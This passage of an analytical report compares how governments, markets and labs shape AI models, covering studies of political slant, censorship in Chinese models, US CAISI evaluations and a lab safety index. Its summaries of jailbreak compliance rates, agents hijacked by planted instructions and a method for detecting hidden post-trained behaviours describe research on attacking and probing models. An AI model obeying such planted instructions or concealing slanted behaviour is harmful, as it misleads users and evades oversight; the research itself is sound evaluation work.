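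In February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not address bias or freedom of speech. Heijmans and colleagues infer from the timing that Britain wanted to avoid appearing to judge ethical questions that might irritate the United States. That week Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. The inference is plausible, but the government was also courting investment, which gave it another reason to sound less restrictive. The labs kept cooperating with the institute under its new name, so the change is stronger evidence of British policy than of the labs' norms.

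### Labs that face more than one government

DeepMind's norm on military work depended more on who owned the lab than on where it was based. For testing and disclosure, access to a market can matter more than ownership or location, which is why the European Commission can question companies in California and Hangzhou. A lab may therefore follow its parent company on whom to sell to and a foreign regulator on what to disclose. Researchers who compare countries by assigning each lab to only one will miss these separate influences.

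American decisions also affect Europeans who have no say in them. In May 2026 AFP reported that major European banks had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, and Mensch said Mistral was developing a cybersecurity product. The following month, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These episodes strengthen the French case for a national supplier, but a supplier whose customers came to it because of American restrictions has little commercial reason to add its own.

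Two governments could also give a lab conflicting orders. The Commission can now demand access to a model that a company offers in Europe, and its evaluators would count as foreign nationals under an American directive like the one of June 2026. The US government lifted that directive about a month before the Commission's powers began, so no lab has yet had to choose between them. A lab in that position could satisfy the US government by withdrawing the model from Europe, but European officials would then be unable to examine a model whose mistakes could still affect Europe over the internet.

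## Measurements of labs and models across countries

Policies, contracts and court filings record what labs and governments say they want. Researchers can also ask models from several countries the same questions and compare the answers, or grade labs on their conduct. If the state-led account is right, models and labs from one country should resemble each other more than they resemble foreign ones.

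### How models describe political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Models' answers to questions about their political opinions change with the wording, so the researchers instead asked each model to describe 3,991 politically prominent people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. They then showed the model each of its descriptions in a new conversation and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They had tagged each person with political positions, such as support for or hostility to the European Union, so they could turn the ratings into a political profile of each model.

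The models' profiles differed most on a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. American models prompted in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than were Chinese models prompted in Chinese, which were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest.

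Models from labs in the same country also differed. In the United States, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to people associated with central planning, and Alibaba's to those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was targeting the Chinese market and Alibaba an international one, which fits the market account.

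The comparison between American and Chinese models changes both the language and the developer's country, so it overstates the effect of the country alone. Each model also judged its own writing, so some of the difference may come from how models interpret tone. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so particular labs' positions may have changed since. The version later published in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* also covered 19 models and reached similar conclusions, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

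### Political censorship in Chinese models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

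Pan and Xu looked for signs that government rules caused the gap:

- Models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Text in Chinese therefore cannot account for the whole gap.
- The gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply more timid or less capable in general.
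- ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one in a version that predated the content rules of August 2023. But it also had academic origins, which could explain its openness equally well.

The researchers do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals. The test with less sensitive questions also has a weakness. Chinese censors have spent decades deleting sensitive material from the internet, so a model trained on what remains might know less about those topics even if its developer ignored the rules. However, such a gap would more naturally produce mistakes than stock refusals.

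Foreign companies can run open-weight Chinese models on their own computers, where filters on Chinese websites do not apply. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 still censored its answers when run this way. The researchers collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On these prompts it skipped the reasoning and, 97% of the time, gave a standard statement favourable to China. Only 3% of the responses were explicit refusals. Because the researchers selected prompts that R1 had censored, these figures show what form the censorship takes, not how common it is.

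A test that counts only refusals can miss most of the censorship. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, reports that the refusal rate in one model family, apparently Alibaba's Qwen, fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the pro-government slant of its answers rose to the top of his scale. An AI judge scored the slant. On a related task, AI judges agreed with a human only 54 to 57% of the time, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

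Frank also shows that a small test can mislead. He paired questions about China with similar ones about Western countries, such as a question about the Tiananmen killings with one about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, and looked for models that treated the two differently. Unequal treatment seemed widespread among 46 models when he used eight prompts, but with 32 it appeared in only a few Chinese models and none of the leading Western ones.

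Not every test finds a national pattern. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that both Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1 refused political prompts that had negligible malicious intent, and that refusals did not depend on which country the prompt concerned. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but Claude and GPT also refused more often when the prompt was in Chinese. In some of these refusals, the model only said that it did not recognise the person.

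Reports differ on how firmly the censorship is fixed in the weights. *Guided Intelligence*, published on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes retrained versions of R1 that refuse fewer political questions and keep their reasoning ability. Both may be right, since a developer can easily tell when a model has stopped refusing but may not notice a slanted answer.

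### The American government's tests

The AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first such report, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and is summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

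| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak | 94% (most secure model) | 8% |
| Followed instructions that an attacker had planted to divert an agent | 12 times as often (most secure model) | Baseline |
| Repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Baseline |

CAISI has a stake in the comparison because it is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This does not make CAISI's measurements false, and Pan and Xu's results on censorship are consistent with them. But CAISI chose to count only the Chinese government's narratives, so its test would not detect a model that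 repeats the US government's.

Some later results are more favourable to Chinese labs. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, a similar share to a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In July, NIST (2026) described Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. An agency that only wanted to disparage Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish either finding.

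The jailbreak results are better evidence about safety norms than the political results are. In 2025 DeepSeek's models avoided questions about Tiananmen but were easily jailbroken into complying with malicious requests. Chinese law put more pressure on the lab to avoid such questions than to refuse malicious requests, so the contrast fits the state-led account. It could also reflect DeepSeek's smaller resources for safety work. GLM-5.2's better result suggests that one Chinese lab can improve its models' resistance to jailbreaks while others under the same government lag.

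### Training data, law and a lab's own choice

A model may avoid a topic because its training data lacked good information, because the law required its developer to restrict the topic, or because the developer wanted to. These causes are easy to confuse because a government that censors the internet also changes the data that labs collect from it, and a lab may agree with a rule that it would have to obey anyway.

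Language models learn most of what they know in pre-training, from huge collections of text. In post-training, which needs much less computing, developers then adjust how the models answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, argues that governments already use written guidelines and sets of refusals to steer post-training. If censorship came from the pre-training data, a model should already show it before post-training.

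*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5 until its internal activity matched that of the finished model on ordinary prompts. The match carried over to other topics but failed on sensitive Chinese politics. With Llama 2, the match held on that subject too. This suggests that Alibaba's post-training introduced the sensitivity, although the researchers do not claim that anyone installed it deliberately.

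Frank's experiments support this. He identified a pattern of internal activity associated with politically sensitive questions and suppressed it. Three of the four models he tested, including one from Microsoft, then gave accurate answers, so the facts were already encoded in them. The fourth often gave fabricated answers.

Training data still has some influence. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites research that found censorship bias even in Western models, by comparing prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China with prompts in traditional characters. Western labs had no duty to censor, so their models probably picked up the bias from training text.

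These tests can distinguish the effects of training data from those of later decisions, but not the effects of legal duties from those of the lab's own choices, because both usually affect the model during post-training. Distinguishing legal duties from the lab's choices requires comparing the same lab under different laws.

| Main cause | Pre-trained model | Same lab's version for foreign users only | Other labs under the same law | If the rule is repealed |
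|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Already shows the behaviour | Keeps it | Alike if they used similar text | Little change until the data changes |
| Legal duty | Shows little of it | Drops it, if a second version is cheap to make | Alike on the topics the law covers | New versions drop it |
| Lab's own choice | Shows little of it | Keeps it, unless foreign customers object | Differ | Little change |

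In the best experiment, a lab would post-train one version of a pre-trained model for the Chinese public and another for foreign users only. The first version would have to pass the Chinese government's content tests. Researchers would then ask both versions the same questions in Chinese and English. If only the version for China censored its answers, legal duty would be the most likely cause. The results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 look a little like this, since it follows the Party line less in the languages of foreign users. But that may also be because its Chinese training text differs from its English text.

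A university could test the influence of training data more cheaply by training two small models, one on ordinary text and one on text without the material that Chinese censors delete, and then giving both the same post-training. However, small models may not behave like frontier models.

R1 may censor outside China because DeepSeek believed in the censorship, or because DeepSeek had already prepared a version for China and a second one would have cost extra. Refusal rates among Chinese models range from 10% to 60%, so each lab's own choices may also play a part. But preference does not explain all of that variation, because ChatGLM predated the rules and a cautious lab may restrict more than the law demands for fear of punishment.

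### A US order on ideological neutrality

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it opposes. Contracts must include both principles, and a supplier that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay for removing its model.

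The order governs what agencies buy, so a lab with no federal customers can ignore it. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions and evaluations. A lab could therefore comply mostly through documents while changing little in practice, as the theory of decoupling predicts. The order still extends the government's influence to trained behaviour, which the appeals court in Washington later accepted as grounds for excluding Anthropic.

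The order's effect should be measurable. All the American models that Buyl and colleagues tested predate it, so their results can serve as a baseline. Researchers could repeat the test with newer models from the same labs and use foreign labs as a comparison. Suppose American models moved 0.05 towards the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, and French and Chinese models moved 0.03 in the same direction. The order could then plausibly account for only the 0.02 difference.

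If labs followed the text of the order, Gemini and Grok should both have moved from opposite ends of the American range toward its middle. If only Gemini moved, the administration's known political preferences would seem to have mattered more than the word "neutrality". Tests of a lab's public chatbot would miss the effect if the lab changed only the version it sells to the government. A lab might also have changed its models before July 2025 because it expected such an order.

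Tijl De Bie, a researcher on the study, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". Buyl and colleagues argue that officials could abuse rules that demand neutrality. They would prefer rules that require labs to disclose the design choices behind a model's views. The proposed test avoids part of this problem because it measures how far models have moved without having to establish which is neutral.

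### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's newest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, grades the labs as well as their models. It uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance, and information sharing. Seven reviewers read the evidence and graded each lab in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before most of the summer's incidents and pauses.

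| Lab | Home | Overall score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American owner | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | Yes |
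| Alibaba | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | No |

With Google DeepMind counted as American, these scores average 1.78 for the United States, 0.74 for China and 0.33 for France. By the method used earlier for six invented labs, about 53% of the variation is between countries and 47% is within them. These shares are calculated from the scores and do not appear in the index. Nearly all of the variation within countries is among the American labs.

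Including Mistral inflates the first figure because a country with only one lab has no internal variation. Without Mistral, 43% of the variation lies between the United States and China. Randomly assigning the eight remaining scores to five American and three Chinese labs would produce a gap between the national averages at least as large as the observed one in 5 of the 56 possible arrangements (about 9%). The result is also sensitive to individual labs, since leaving out xAI as well raises the share between countries to 74%.

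The gap between US and Chinese labs also depends on the subject. With letter grades converted to numbers, the difference between the two countries accounts for about 73% of the variation in grades for risk assessment but less than 1% for current harms. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on those tests. Current harms covers areas such as safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking and military use. Zhipu and Alibaba got better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI.

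Differences in disclosure may explain part of the gap in risk assessment, because the reviewers relied on public documents and the labs' own survey answers. A lab that tests its models privately and publishes nothing looks much like one that does no testing. The five labs that answered the survey are also the top five overall. Whether a lab answered accounts for about 61% of the variation in all nine scores, more than its country does. Answering may have improved a lab's grade by providing evidence, or careful labs may be more willing to answer.

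The reviewers' outlook can also affect the grades. They include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have long warned about catastrophic risk from AI, and Sneha Revanur, who leads a group that campaigns for regulation. One of the seven, Yi Zeng, works in China. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether he judged Chinese labs differently from the other reviewers. One indicator records whether a lab answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

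The index also attributes the Chinese labs' ratings largely to their regulatory environment, and criticises leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity". By this standard, a lab earns more credit for setting its own norms than for obeying good rules. This is a reasonable way to judge a lab's initiative, but it disadvantages labs that take direction from the state, even if their models are equally safe.

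Changes since the previous edition, from winter 2025, are easier to interpret than national averages because the institute kept most of its indicators the same. Meta rose from D to D+ and xAI fell from D to F under the same government. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. These similar changes fit the market account better than the lab-led one.
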